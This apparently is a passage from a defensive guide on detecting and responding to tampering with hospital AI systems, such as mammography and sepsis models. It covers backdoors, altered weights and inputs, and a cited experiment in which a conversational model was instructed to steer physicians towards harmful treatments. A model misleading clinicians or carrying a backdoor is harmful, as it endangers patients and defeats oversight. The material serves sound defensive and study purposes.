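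A hospital without access to the weights can ask the supplier to run the test on the version that was in use at the time, but the result is much less convincing if the supplier's systems are under suspicion. If the supplier has deleted that version, the hospital can only compare the stored answers with the patients' records.

### Why patient outcomes are slow to reveal a problem

Replay uses stored inputs, so it doesn't reveal problems with the images arriving now. The hospital has to examine live performance to find those. The most direct measure is how many patients with the disease the model flags, but this can take years to determine.

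Suppose the programme wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 by comparing two equal periods, one before the suspected tampering and one after. The average of the two rates is 0.85, and the formula gives:

- 1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.990
- 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.420
- n = (0.990 + 0.420)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 199 cancers in each period

The programme sees 180 cancers a year, so each period has to last about 13 months. Detecting a smaller fall, to 0.85, would take about 685 cancers per period, or nearly four years each.

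The programme also has to wait to learn which women had cancers that screening missed. Larsen and colleagues counted interval cancers for 24 months after a negative screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), an evaluation of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, used 39 months of follow-up. After 13 months of screening and 24 months of follow-up, the programme would have its full count about three years after the tampering began.

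Reliable data on past performance shorten the wait. If the hospital already knew from many years of data that the sensitivity was 0.90, it would need only about 86 cancers from the new period, which would take six months of screening plus the follow-up.

Outcomes are more useful when the disease becomes apparent quickly and the fall in sensitivity is large. The council's governance guide uses the example of a sepsis model whose sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.60. By the same formula, detecting that drop requires 49 patients with sepsis in each period. A hospital that treats 15 such patients a week would reach that number in less than four weeks, and would know most of the diagnoses within days.

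For screening, the hospital should watch quantities that change sooner, such as the distribution of scores, the number of marks and how often radiologists overrule the AI. Checking these separately for each clinic and scanner is better, though it creates more false alarms. If the hospital checks 20 clinics every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one a week (1 − 0.95²⁰). Lowering the false-alarm chance to 0.25% per clinic reduces this to about 5%, but means missing some smaller changes.

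### Telling tampering from drift, new equipment and updates

A sudden change in the number of marks can have an innocent cause. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a mammography AI began to recall about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images by an amount people could hardly see. Adjusting the AI's threshold returned the recall rate to normal. An investigator who looked only at the images and the recall rate could easily have suspected an attack.

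These changes are probably common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines in the United Kingdom and found up to seven versions of the workstation software in use on a single model of machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine and concluded that its performance differed considerably between them. The mammograms included only 130 cancers, so the sensitivity figures for each type must be imprecise. When the Google system ran live at 12 British sites, its developers found that the images differed enough from earlier ones to require a new threshold.

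The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to run old images through the current system. If they get the same results as before, the model probably hasn't changed and the investigator should look at what is different about the new images. If they get different results, something in the model, code or settings has changed.

| Cause | When the change appears | Results for old images | What would confirm it |
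|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in patients or practice | Usually gradually | Same | A matching change in patients' ages, referrals or disease rates |
| New scanner or image processing | On the day of installation, on the affected machines | Same | Image headers and the engineer's service record |
| Vendor update | On the release date, often at several hospitals | Different | A signed release that the vendor confirms |
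| Altered model, code or settings | From the date of the alteration, or only when a trigger appears | Different, unless no old image has the trigger | A file or setting that no authorised change explains |
| Altered incoming images | At any time, perhaps for only a few patients | Same | A difference from the scanner's original |

Image headers help here because they record the machine's model, software version and dose level, and often its processing settings. Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers store the processing settings in different places, and that one Hologic field can contain up to 145 separate items. It is therefore worth finding the right fields before an incident. An intruder can edit a header, so the investigator should check it against the engineer's record of the visit.

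Another useful check is to image a phantom, a test object that imitates breast tissue, and compare the result with an image taken before the change. If the phantom and its position are the same, differences between patients can't explain a difference between the images. A normal phantom image doesn't rule out a problem, however, because the processing may treat real breasts differently.

An attack on one group of patients is the hardest to distinguish from an innocent fault. Abtahi and colleagues point out that if a model misses more cancers in one ethnic group, people may assume this is a familiar inequality in healthcare and not investigate. They add that privacy rules can make it harder to compare cases across hospitals. Comparing the model with an older version also helps here. If the older version misses these cancers equally often, the problem predates the update. If only the newer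 version misses them, the manufacturer should examine the data it added between the two versions. A fault found only in the newer version wouldn't prove an attack, because a badly chosen batch of genuine images could have the same effect.

### Restoring, revalidating and monitoring

Before a model returns to use, the council's governance guide requires the hospital to find and remove the root cause. It also requires the hospital to test the model on its original benchmarks and on data from the period of the incident, and to carry out a clinical review of whether any patients need follow-up.

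The demand for a root cause is sensible, but it may be impossible to meet if the logs are gone. Applied strictly, it would then keep a useful model out of service indefinitely. A reasonable alternative is to remove every route the attacker could have used. The hospital can rebuild the server from clean software, replace all passwords and keys, install a signed copy of the model and record that the cause remains unknown. Reinstalling the model on the old server is not enough, because the intruder may still have access.

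Going back to an earlier version of the model is often the fastest repair. The council's third-party guide recommends an abbreviated revalidation of the earlier version in the current environment. That is adequate for the model itself if its hash matches a version the hospital has already tested, but the environment needs more attention. If the hospital has upgraded its scanners since it last used the old version, even a genuine model could start to recall four times as many women. The team should therefore include recent images from every type of scanner in the revalidation.

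If a model always gives the same output for the same input, the team can require the restored copy to match the approved version on every archived case. If the approved version flagged 162 of 180 known cancers, the restored copy should flag the same 162. A copy that flags a different 162 has the same sensitivity but differs from the approved version. For cases from the period of the incident, the team should check accuracy on the clean original inputs and keep the altered inputs to test whether the new controls reject them.

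The hospital may also want to test whether the restored system resists attack. The AI agents that Eniolade tested could run a written set of security tests cheaply enough to repeat after every repair. The results still need checking, because the weakest of the three models made an arithmetic error in one run and submitted an empty file in another. Tests of this kind also do not rule out a backdoor in a model.

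The model can then run for two weeks with its results hidden. In the screening programme, that would cover about 1,150 women, and the model should mark about 98 of them. The count would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so the team would notice a large error in the threshold or preprocessing. The team would see only about seven cancers, too few to measure sensitivity. If the counts and scores look normal, the hospital can show the results at one clinic and then at the others.

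After that, replaying 200 archived cases each night is an easy way to notice a new change to the model. The software should choose different cases each night, so that an intruder can't prepare correct answers in advance, and it should run the comparison from a separate machine. The third-party guide also recommends closer monitoring during recovery and criteria for declaring the incident over. The hospital should write down the criteria before it sees the test results, when it will be less tempted to accept whatever the model has achieved. If the attacker came in through the supplier, the hospital should keep the supplier's remote connection closed until the supplier has shown that its systems are clean.

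## Judging harm to patients

Rerunning the cases through a trusted copy of the model may show that 300 patients received a wrong result, but not whether any of them came to harm. A radiologist may have recalled a woman even though the model failed to mark her mammogram, or a pharmacist may have stopped a dangerous dose. To judge the harm, the team has to trace each wrong result to the clinician's decision, the treatment the patient received or missed, and the effect on the patient's health.

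### From a wrong output to an injury

| Altered output | Clinician's decision | Effect on treatment | Possible outcome | What could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mark on a mammogram | Doesn't recall the woman | Cancer treatment starts months or years late | More advanced cancer, harsher treatment, death | The radiologist sees the tumour; the woman notices a lump |
| False mark on a mammogram | Recalls a healthy woman | A biopsy she didn't need | Anxiety, bleeding, infection | The radiologist dismisses the mark; further images are normal |
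| Suppressed sepsis alert | Doesn't examine the patient | Antibiotics start hours late | Organ damage, death | Routine checks by nurses |
| Penicillin allergy missing from a summary | Prescribes a penicillin | The patient takes it | Severe allergic reaction | Pharmacy software, the pharmacist, the patient |

Hospitals can trace many of these steps in ordinary records. Suppose someone tampered with a guideline, causing a note assistant to leave penicillin allergies out of its summaries, and physicians read 400 of those summaries. The allergy lists show that 40 of the patients are allergic to penicillin. The prescribing system shows that physicians ordered a penicillin for six of them, and the pharmacy's records show that it stopped four of those orders. The team therefore has two patients to contact immediately and four near misses to study.

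The injuries in the table are examples of indirect harm, which follows from a decision based on wrong information. The UK's medicines and devices regulator considers this the most probable kind of harm from medical software. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software as a medical device* (2025) lists six examples:

- misdiagnosis
- delayed diagnosis
- delayed treatment
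- inappropriate treatment
- absence of treatment
- transfusion of inappropriate materials

The causes it gives include false positive and false negative results, imprecise results and poor calibration. Its AI examples include a triage tool that misses signs of stroke on a brain image, and a scribe that adds advice nobody gave during the appointment. Under computer security, it mentions the loss of an alarm and the corruption of patient data in transit, and tampering can produce all of these problems.

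The list is useful for recognising harm but not for measuring it. "Misdiagnosis" and "absence of treatment" describe errors in care, not what happened to the patient's body. A stroke that doctors recognise ten minutes late and one they recognise the next day are both delayed diagnoses, so the incident record should also state the length of the delay and its effect on the patient.

### The missed-cancer calculation

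Suppose tampering cuts the sensitivity of the model in the hypothetical screening programme from 0.90 to 0.80 for a whole year:

- 30,000 × 0.006 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 18 extra cancers that the model doesn't mark
- 18 × 0.5 = 9 that the programme misses, if radiologists catch half of them

The first line depends on how the programme measures sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 0.541 for Google's system and 0.437 for the first human reader. These figures are low partly because the follow-up lasted 39 months. The same proportional loss would reduce 0.541 to 0.481, a drop of six percentage points rather than ten. An investigator should therefore use the product's own sensitivity figure and count cancers over the follow-up period used for that figure.

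The result counts missed cancers, not deaths. Some of the nine would grow so slowly that a delay made no difference, while others would spread before the next screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that even MASAI, the large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, did not measure deaths from breast cancer. To estimate deaths from the nine missed cancers, a team needs survival data by stage and length of delay, and should show those assumptions separately.

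### Whether a clinician would catch the error

The assumption that radiologists catch half of the unmarked cancers looks slightly optimistic. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to interpret 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

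This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Eye-tracking data supported that explanation, although the differences were small. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in a different setup. A second radiologist reviewed each mammogram with marks on it from a first reader, which was either an AI or another radiologist. The second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed (38%). They corrected a larger share of the false positives, 193 of 394 (49%).

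If radiologists caught 39% of the 18 extra cancers left unmarked by the model, the programme would miss about 11 (18 × 0.61). It would miss about five if radiologists did as well as they do unaided, and all 18 if nobody looked at the unmarked images. One of the 18 might have been missed even if the model had marked it, because the second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

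Both studies used small collections of images with far more cancers and errors than normal screening. AuntMinnie's trade report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the NHS experiment as a pilot whose authors advise caution. The 39% figure may also be too low for tampering, because cancers that a sound AI misses tend to be small or faint, whereas an attacker hides marks that the model would normally have made, often on cancers that are easier to see.

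Wrong results an AI displays can mislead as much as missing marks. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

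| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers, not a real product, supplied the suggestions, and the error rate was much higher than in normal use. However, an attacker could copy this pattern by waiting until clinicians trust a model before tampering with it.

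### When the assistant tries to mislead

A conversational assistant may be harder to resist than a mark on an image because it gives reasons and answers the doctor's questions. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in the October preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, all cared for critically ill patients with brain or nerve conditions. They made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI.

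Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the model had been instructed to influence.

| Result | Model instructed to help | Model instructed to mislead |
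|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

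These figures matter for detection as well as harm. If two in 225 physicians suspect manipulation, about 258 would have to use the assistant for a 90% chance that at least one would suspect it (1 − (223/225)²⁵⁸). But 49 of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions noticed something odd. At that rate, eight physicians would be enough for a 90% chance of at least one vague complaint. A hospital should therefore look into reports that an assistant "seems off today", although an assistant that is working properly will prompt some of these too.

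The experiment has two main limits as a guide to real harm. It used stored cases, so no colleague, pharmacist or change in the patient's condition could interrupt a bad decision. It also compared a misleading assistant with one that steered physicians towards the right answer, not with physicians working alone, so the 47 points include the loss of good advice. Even so, it is strong evidence that a physician's expertise and final say should not be the only safeguard. In practice, the attack is equivalent to changing an assistant's standing instructions.

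Review by physicians worked better against poor advice that wasn't designed to mislead. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical-care physicians advice from an imperfect AI on six difficult treatment decisions. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. A less prescriptive form of advice led to worse decisions (42.9%). The researchers think weak recommendations prompted the physicians to reconsider the case.

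The two experiments are compatible. The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment could reject a bare recommendation and move on, while those in Barrit and colleagues' experiment were conversing with a model that had a harmful target. Since the tasks and patients also differed, nobody can yet say how much of the difference in results comes from the conversation.

### Training, explanations and deciding first

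Training doctors to question AI is not a reliable remedy. Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose AI suggestions contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that consulting the AI was optional and only about 70% did so. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

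Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which the accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased AI predictions. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used restored little of the lost accuracy.

Another precaution is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. But Bihorac cites an experiment with recorded heart sounds in which 48 physicians did no better overall after committing to their own judgement first. Even so, if the system saved the first opinion, investigators can see whether the AI's output changed the clinician's mind.

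The law may also discourage doctors from overruling a model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A manufacturer's statement that the physician makes the final decision is therefore weak evidence of how often physicians will correct a wrong output. The team should check what physicians decided in the affected cases, and use a general estimate of how often they catch errors only where the records are missing.

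### Scoring severity and likelihood

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treats risk as a combination of how severe a harm is and how likely it is to occur. Manufacturers can define their own levels of severity. A common scale has five:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | An extra mammogram that proves normal |
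| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment | A mild rash from the wrong antibiotic |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment | An infection after an unnecessary biopsy |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury | Organ damage after late treatment for sepsis |
| Catastrophic | Death | Death from a cancer found too late |

One missing mark could lead to any of these levels of harm, or to none. If the team scores only the worst possibility, it will rate almost every attack on a diagnostic model as catastrophic, and the scale won't help it set priorities. Estimating how many patients might suffer each level of harm is better.

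Likelihood is harder to estimate when the cause is an attacker. If a pump's valve fails once in 100,000 uses, the manufacturer can reasonably expect a similar rate next year. An attacker chooses when to act, may attack every hospital that uses the same product in one night, and may try again once a method works. A record of no attacks is therefore weak evidence about next year. Security assessors instead rate exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a flaw given the access, skill and tools required.

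The team can still estimate the probability that tampering will harm a patient. If tampering leads to nine missed cancers among 30,000 women screened, the chance is 0.03% for each woman. Once an attack has happened, the team needs to know how many patients were exposed and how likely each was to be harmed. It no longer has to guess whether someone will use the flaw, though how easily the flaw can be exploited still matters for preventing another attack.

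#### CVSS and its medical version

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its basic score combines exploitability with the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose any staff member who can log in to an AI server can overwrite the screening model's weights. The attacker needs local access (0.55), no special conditions (0.77), an ordinary account (0.62) and no help from another user (0.85). The effect on integrity is high (0.56), and the other two properties are unaffected. The remaining numbers are constants in version 3 of the system:

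- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60
- Score = 1.83 + 3.60 = 5.43, which CVSS rounds up to 5.5, or "medium"

The score would be the same if the file belonged to a model that predicts the hospital's laundry needs. A hospital can adjust for this by rating integrity as highly important on that server, which multiplies the 0.56 by 1.5 and raises the score to 7.3, or "high". The hospital has to remember to make this adjustment, because a score published for all customers doesn't normally include it.

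Coley and Chase (2019) wrote a medical version of CVSS, *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, under contract to the FDA. They argue that CVSS, designed for office computer systems, doesn't adequately reflect clinical settings or patient safety. Their version leads the assessor through a series of questions. If an answer suggests that patients could be at risk, the assessor sees a flag that a separate hazard analysis may be necessary, but the flag doesn't raise the score.

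If the assessor doesn't know an answer, the rubric assigns the worst-case one. For the weights file, the score would rise from 5.5 to 6.5 if the assessor didn't know whether an attacker could reach the flaw over the network. Coley and Chase also recommend assessment by a group with knowledge of security, engineering, patient health and clinical work. The FDA has qualified the rubric, used with CVSS version 3.0, for urgent disclosures of flaws in devices already in use. The agency wants the individual ratings published alongside the score.

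#### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers assess whether the risk of patient harm is sufficiently controlled. They consider how likely someone is to exploit a flaw, how that would affect the device's safety and essential performance, and how severe the harm would be. The risk is uncontrolled if existing safeguards leave an unacceptable chance of harm. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, cites an example of controlled risk from the guidance, in which malware infects a computer used with a device but doesn't affect how the device works.

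For the weights file, whether the risk is controlled depends on the other safeguards. If the software loads only files signed by the manufacturer, the overwritten file won't load and the risk is controlled. If the software doesn't check signatures, the radiologist is the only remaining safeguard. Taib and colleagues' result makes it hard to call that sufficient, so the risk should count as uncontrolled.

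The methods disagree most clearly when the same server has a second flaw that lets an outsider copy patient records without logging in.

| Method | Any logged-in user can overwrite the weights | An outsider can copy patient records |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS basic score | 5.5, medium | 7.5, high |
| ISO 14971 severity | Up to catastrophic | No physical injury to rate |
| FDA guidance | Uncontrolled, unless another safeguard blocks the altered file | Not patient harm |

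CVSS ranks the data leak above the overwritten weights, and the other two methods reverse that order. The FDA's guidance excludes loss of confidential information from its definition of patient harm, as the National Law Review explains. The leak is still serious and may break privacy law, but it calls for a different response. A hospital that sorted its work by CVSS score alone would repair the leak while the model continued to miss cancers. CVSS is better for deciding which flaws to patch before anyone has exploited them. After an attack, the hospital should order its work by severity and the number of patients exposed.

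### Choosing whom to recheck

The team should first contact patients for whom quick action can still prevent harm, even if a slower disease would eventually be worse. A reasonable order is:

1. Patients who may still be receiving a wrong drug or dose, on the same day.
2. Patients whose condition could worsen within hours or days, such as those with a suppressed sepsis alert or a brain scan wrongly reported as normal, also on the same day.
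3. Patients with a changed result and a disease that develops more slowly, such as most cancers found by screening, within days or weeks.
4. Patients whose results the team can't reconstruct because the stored inputs or logs are gone, starting with those whose doctors relied on the AI most.

Patients whose results stayed the same in a complete replay don't normally need a recheck, provided that the inputs were genuine.

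Replay can greatly reduce the work. Suppose an attacker suppressed one in nine of the screening model's marks at random, which cuts its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. In a normal year the model marks about 2,548 women, 162 of whom have cancer. A replay of the full year would identify:

- 2,548 ÷ 9 ≈ 283 women who should have had a mark
- 162 ÷ 9 = 18 of them with cancer

If radiologists recalled nine of the 18 anyway, the team has at most 274 mammograms to re-read, with nine missed cancers among them. That is about one in 30, compared with one in 3,300 among all the women screened. Two radiologists could re-read 274 mammograms in a few days. They should see the restored marks, because the first readers missed these cancers without them. Women whose images still look suspicious need further tests, and the programme could offer the others an earlier screening.

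Re-reading the archived image doesn't help if the attacker removed the tumour from it. The team then needs the scanner's original image or a new scan.

Rechecking patients can also cause harm. Giving all 283 women a biopsy would injure some healthy people, so the team should start with records and stored images, then use simple tests, and reserve invasive tests for patients with a specific reason to have them. If a false mark led to an unnecessary biopsy, the team can't undo the biopsy, but it can correct the woman's record so that a later doctor doesn't treat her as a high-risk patient.

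### What to tell patients

A patient mainly needs to know whether the incident affected her result and what she should do next. The hospital should tell her when the wrong result occurred, what it has checked, what care it is offering and whom she can call. It can say that someone interfered with the software without describing the method. Legal duties to inform patients differ between countries, but a patient who needs a new test should know the real reason for it. If a letter calls the test a routine recall, she might postpone it.

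The wording should reflect what the hospital has actually checked:

- **Changed result:** "The software did not mark an area that it should have marked. Two radiologists have looked again and would like you to come in this week."
- **Unchanged result:** "We ran your images through a clean copy of the software and got the same result."
- **Unknown result:** "We no longer have the records needed to check your result, so we are offering you another examination."

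"We have no evidence that any patient was harmed" is misleading if nobody has looked at the patients' records. The hospital should say that it has not yet finished reviewing the records and give a date for the next update.

It is less clear whether the hospital should write to the roughly 29,700 women whose results didn't change. A letter would worry many of them for no medical benefit, but they may otherwise learn of the attack from the news and wonder about their own results. A public notice with a telephone line is a reasonable compromise if the replay was complete. If it covered only a sample, the hospital can't tell an individual woman that her result was unaffected, and the case for writing to everyone is stronger.

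Patients with urgent needs should be told before the investigation is finished. If a patient may be taking a drug he is allergic to, a doctor should phone him immediately and explain the rest later.

### Harm that never becomes visible

Much of the harm from wrong clinical outputs looks like ordinary illness. Sánchez describes an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Nobody had tampered with it. Doctors saw one patient at a time and hadn't recognised how poorly it worked. A model that an attacker had degraded to the same level could also remain in use.

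Doctors may also fail to learn from patients' outcomes that an AI is wrong. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a treatment and those who would not. Physicians who treated a series of these patients saw results that contradicted the classification, but still struggled to learn that it was wrong.

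Even a careful count may be inconclusive, as the screening example shows. In a normal year, the model leaves 18 cancers unmarked and radiologists miss nine of them. In the year of tampering, the model leaves 36 unmarked and radiologists miss 18. The difference of nine is less than twice its typical chance variation (√(9 + 18) ≈ 5.2), so the programme couldn't reliably tell the attack from a bad year by counting missed cancers.

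The totals also do not show which women the attack harmed. Nine of the 18 missed cancers would have been missed without the tampering, so for each of the 18 women there is a 50% chance that the attack was responsible. Replay can show which of these women lost a mark because of the tampering, but it remains uncertain whether the radiologist would have acted on the mark and whether earlier treatment would have changed the woman's outcome.

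Public data on cyberattacks are no better at showing such harm. Reina and Griesinger (2024), in *Towards a toolbox for characterising cyber incidents in health*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call the available data on harm "sparse or contradictory". They cite the EU's cybersecurity agency, which counted 215 incidents in European healthcare between January 2021 and March 2023 but couldn't accurately measure how delayed care had affected patients' health. Measuring this would require medical monitoring, an investigation of causes and long follow-up, all of which cost money. The number of injuries is therefore unknown and may not be low.

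Reina and Griesinger propose an ontology, an organised set of terms and the relations between them, so that hospitals can describe incidents consistently. It has four categories, which would apply to one woman in the screening example as follows:

| Category | Entry for one patient |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Unauthorised change to model weights |
| IT infrastructure | The server that runs the mammography model |
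| Enabling technology | The AI model that marks suspicious areas |
| Health impact | Cancer diagnosis delayed by 14 months |

The ontology takes its terms for health impacts from an international vocabulary that device regulators already use for adverse events. Shared terms would make it easier to combine cases from many hospitals and look for patterns too small to see at one hospital. The ontology is one part of a planned toolbox, and it doesn't establish that an attack caused an injury. To establish that, someone still has to work out what would have happened to the patient without the attack.

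The British health technology trade association ABHI (2026) argues that AI's harms are "indirect and aggregate" and that regulators need to monitor performance as well as individual events. Its members have a stake in how regulators do this, but the case of the sepsis model supports the argument.

A hospital can do the same in its own incident record by keeping three separate figures: confirmed injuries, patients with changed results and unknown outcomes, and the estimated number of further cases. For the screening programme on the day after the replay, these might be no confirmed injuries, 283 women with missing marks, and about 11 missed cancers (range 5 to 18). As the rechecks proceed, the number of confirmed injuries should rise and the number of unknown outcomes should fall. The hospital should also arrange to match all 30,000 women against the cancer registry two or three years later.

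## Reporting an incident in the United States

On the day after the replay, the screening programme knows of 283 women with missing marks and estimates that it missed about 11 cancers, but it has not confirmed any injury. If the programme were in the United States, the manufacturer would probably have to report the attack at that point, but the hospital might not have to. No federal law makes tampering with a clinical AI system reportable in itself. The existing reporting duties depend on whether a medical device has malfunctioned or hurt someone, whether an outsider has accessed patient data, and whether the model is one of the very largest.

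The table lists the main reporting duties as of early December 2026. HIPAA is the federal health-privacy law. CIRCIA is a cyber-incident law whose detailed rule is still pending, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency that will receive CIRCIA reports.

| Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device manufacturer | A death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed, or a malfunction likely to contribute to one if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days after becoming aware |
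| Device manufacturer | A reportable event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or a written request from the FDA | FDA | 5 work days after becoming aware |
| Hospital | A death to which a device may have contributed | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days after becoming aware |
| Hospital | A serious injury to which a device may have contributed | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days after becoming aware |
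| Device manufacturer or importer | A correction or removal that it starts in order to reduce a risk to health | FDA | 10 working days after starting |
| Hospital or other organisation under HIPAA | A breach of unsecured patient data | Patients and the health department; also the media if more than 500 people in one state are affected | 60 calendar days after discovery at most; the department's copy can wait until 60 days after the end of the year if fewer than 500 people are affected |
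| Critical-infrastructure operator, once the CIRCIA rule takes effect | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment |
| Frontier developer, California | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Frontier developer, New York, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred; 24 hours as in California |

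### Device reports to the FDA

The manufacturer has the widest duty. Under federal regulations, it must report within 30 calendar days of learning information "from any source" that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

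The malfunction trigger is the most useful for tampering because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. The regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so a screening model that stops marking cancers has malfunctioned even if an intruder caused the failure. In a 2024 notice, the FDA said that malfunctions account for most of the device reports it receives each year.

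The manufacturer's duty to report is less clear when an attacker alters the image but not the model, because the manufacturer can argue that its software worked to specification on the file it received. The regulation doesn't address this case directly, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that argument if its product is supposed to check that images are genuine.

The manufacturer must report on time even if its investigation is unfinished. It has to investigate each event, evaluate its cause and get missing information from the hospital. Anything it could learn by testing the device counts as "reasonably known" to it, arguably including the results of a replay. If it still lacks information on day 30, it reports what it has, explains the gaps and sends a supplement later.

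The manufacturer's deadline shortens to five work days once it knows that a reportable event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health (eCFR, *In which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*). A poisoned update that has gone to 50 hospitals would probably meet this test.

Hospitals have narrower reporting duties than manufacturers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, report serious injuries to the manufacturer, and send the FDA an annual report. They don't have to report malfunctions, although the FDA accepts voluntary reports. The hospital rules don't cover ordinary physicians' offices.

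The hospital is often the first to notice that a weights file has changed, but these rules do not require it to tell anyone until it has reason to think that a patient has died or suffered a serious injury. The manufacturer's 30 days start only when the manufacturer finds out, so a prompt telephone call from the hospital is useful even when the rules do not require one.

### Corrections, and the exemption for quick repairs

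Repairing the device can require a separate report. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* covers any correction or removal that a manufacturer or importer starts to reduce a risk to health. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports and Records*, the report is due within 10 working days of starting the work. A correction includes modifying or adjusting a device in place, so replacing a weights file or adding a signature check would qualify. If a hospital restores its own copy from backup, the rule doesn't apply because the manufacturer didn't start the repair.

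*Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (eCFR, 2024) sets a low threshold for "risk to health", which includes temporary or reversible harm and even cases where the probability of serious harm is remote. A manufacturer doesn't have to report information again if it has already given it to the FDA in a device report. Routine servicing and changes that only improve performance are also exempt, but the manufacturer must keep records of corrections it doesn't report.

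The FDA's 2016 guidance on cybersecurity after sale offers a further exemption. If a vulnerability creates an uncontrolled risk of patient harm, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the correction report when the manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers about it, describes interim protections and plans a repair.
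3. Within 60 days, it fixes the vulnerability, tests the change and distributes it.
4. It belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about threats, and gives that organisation its notices to customers.

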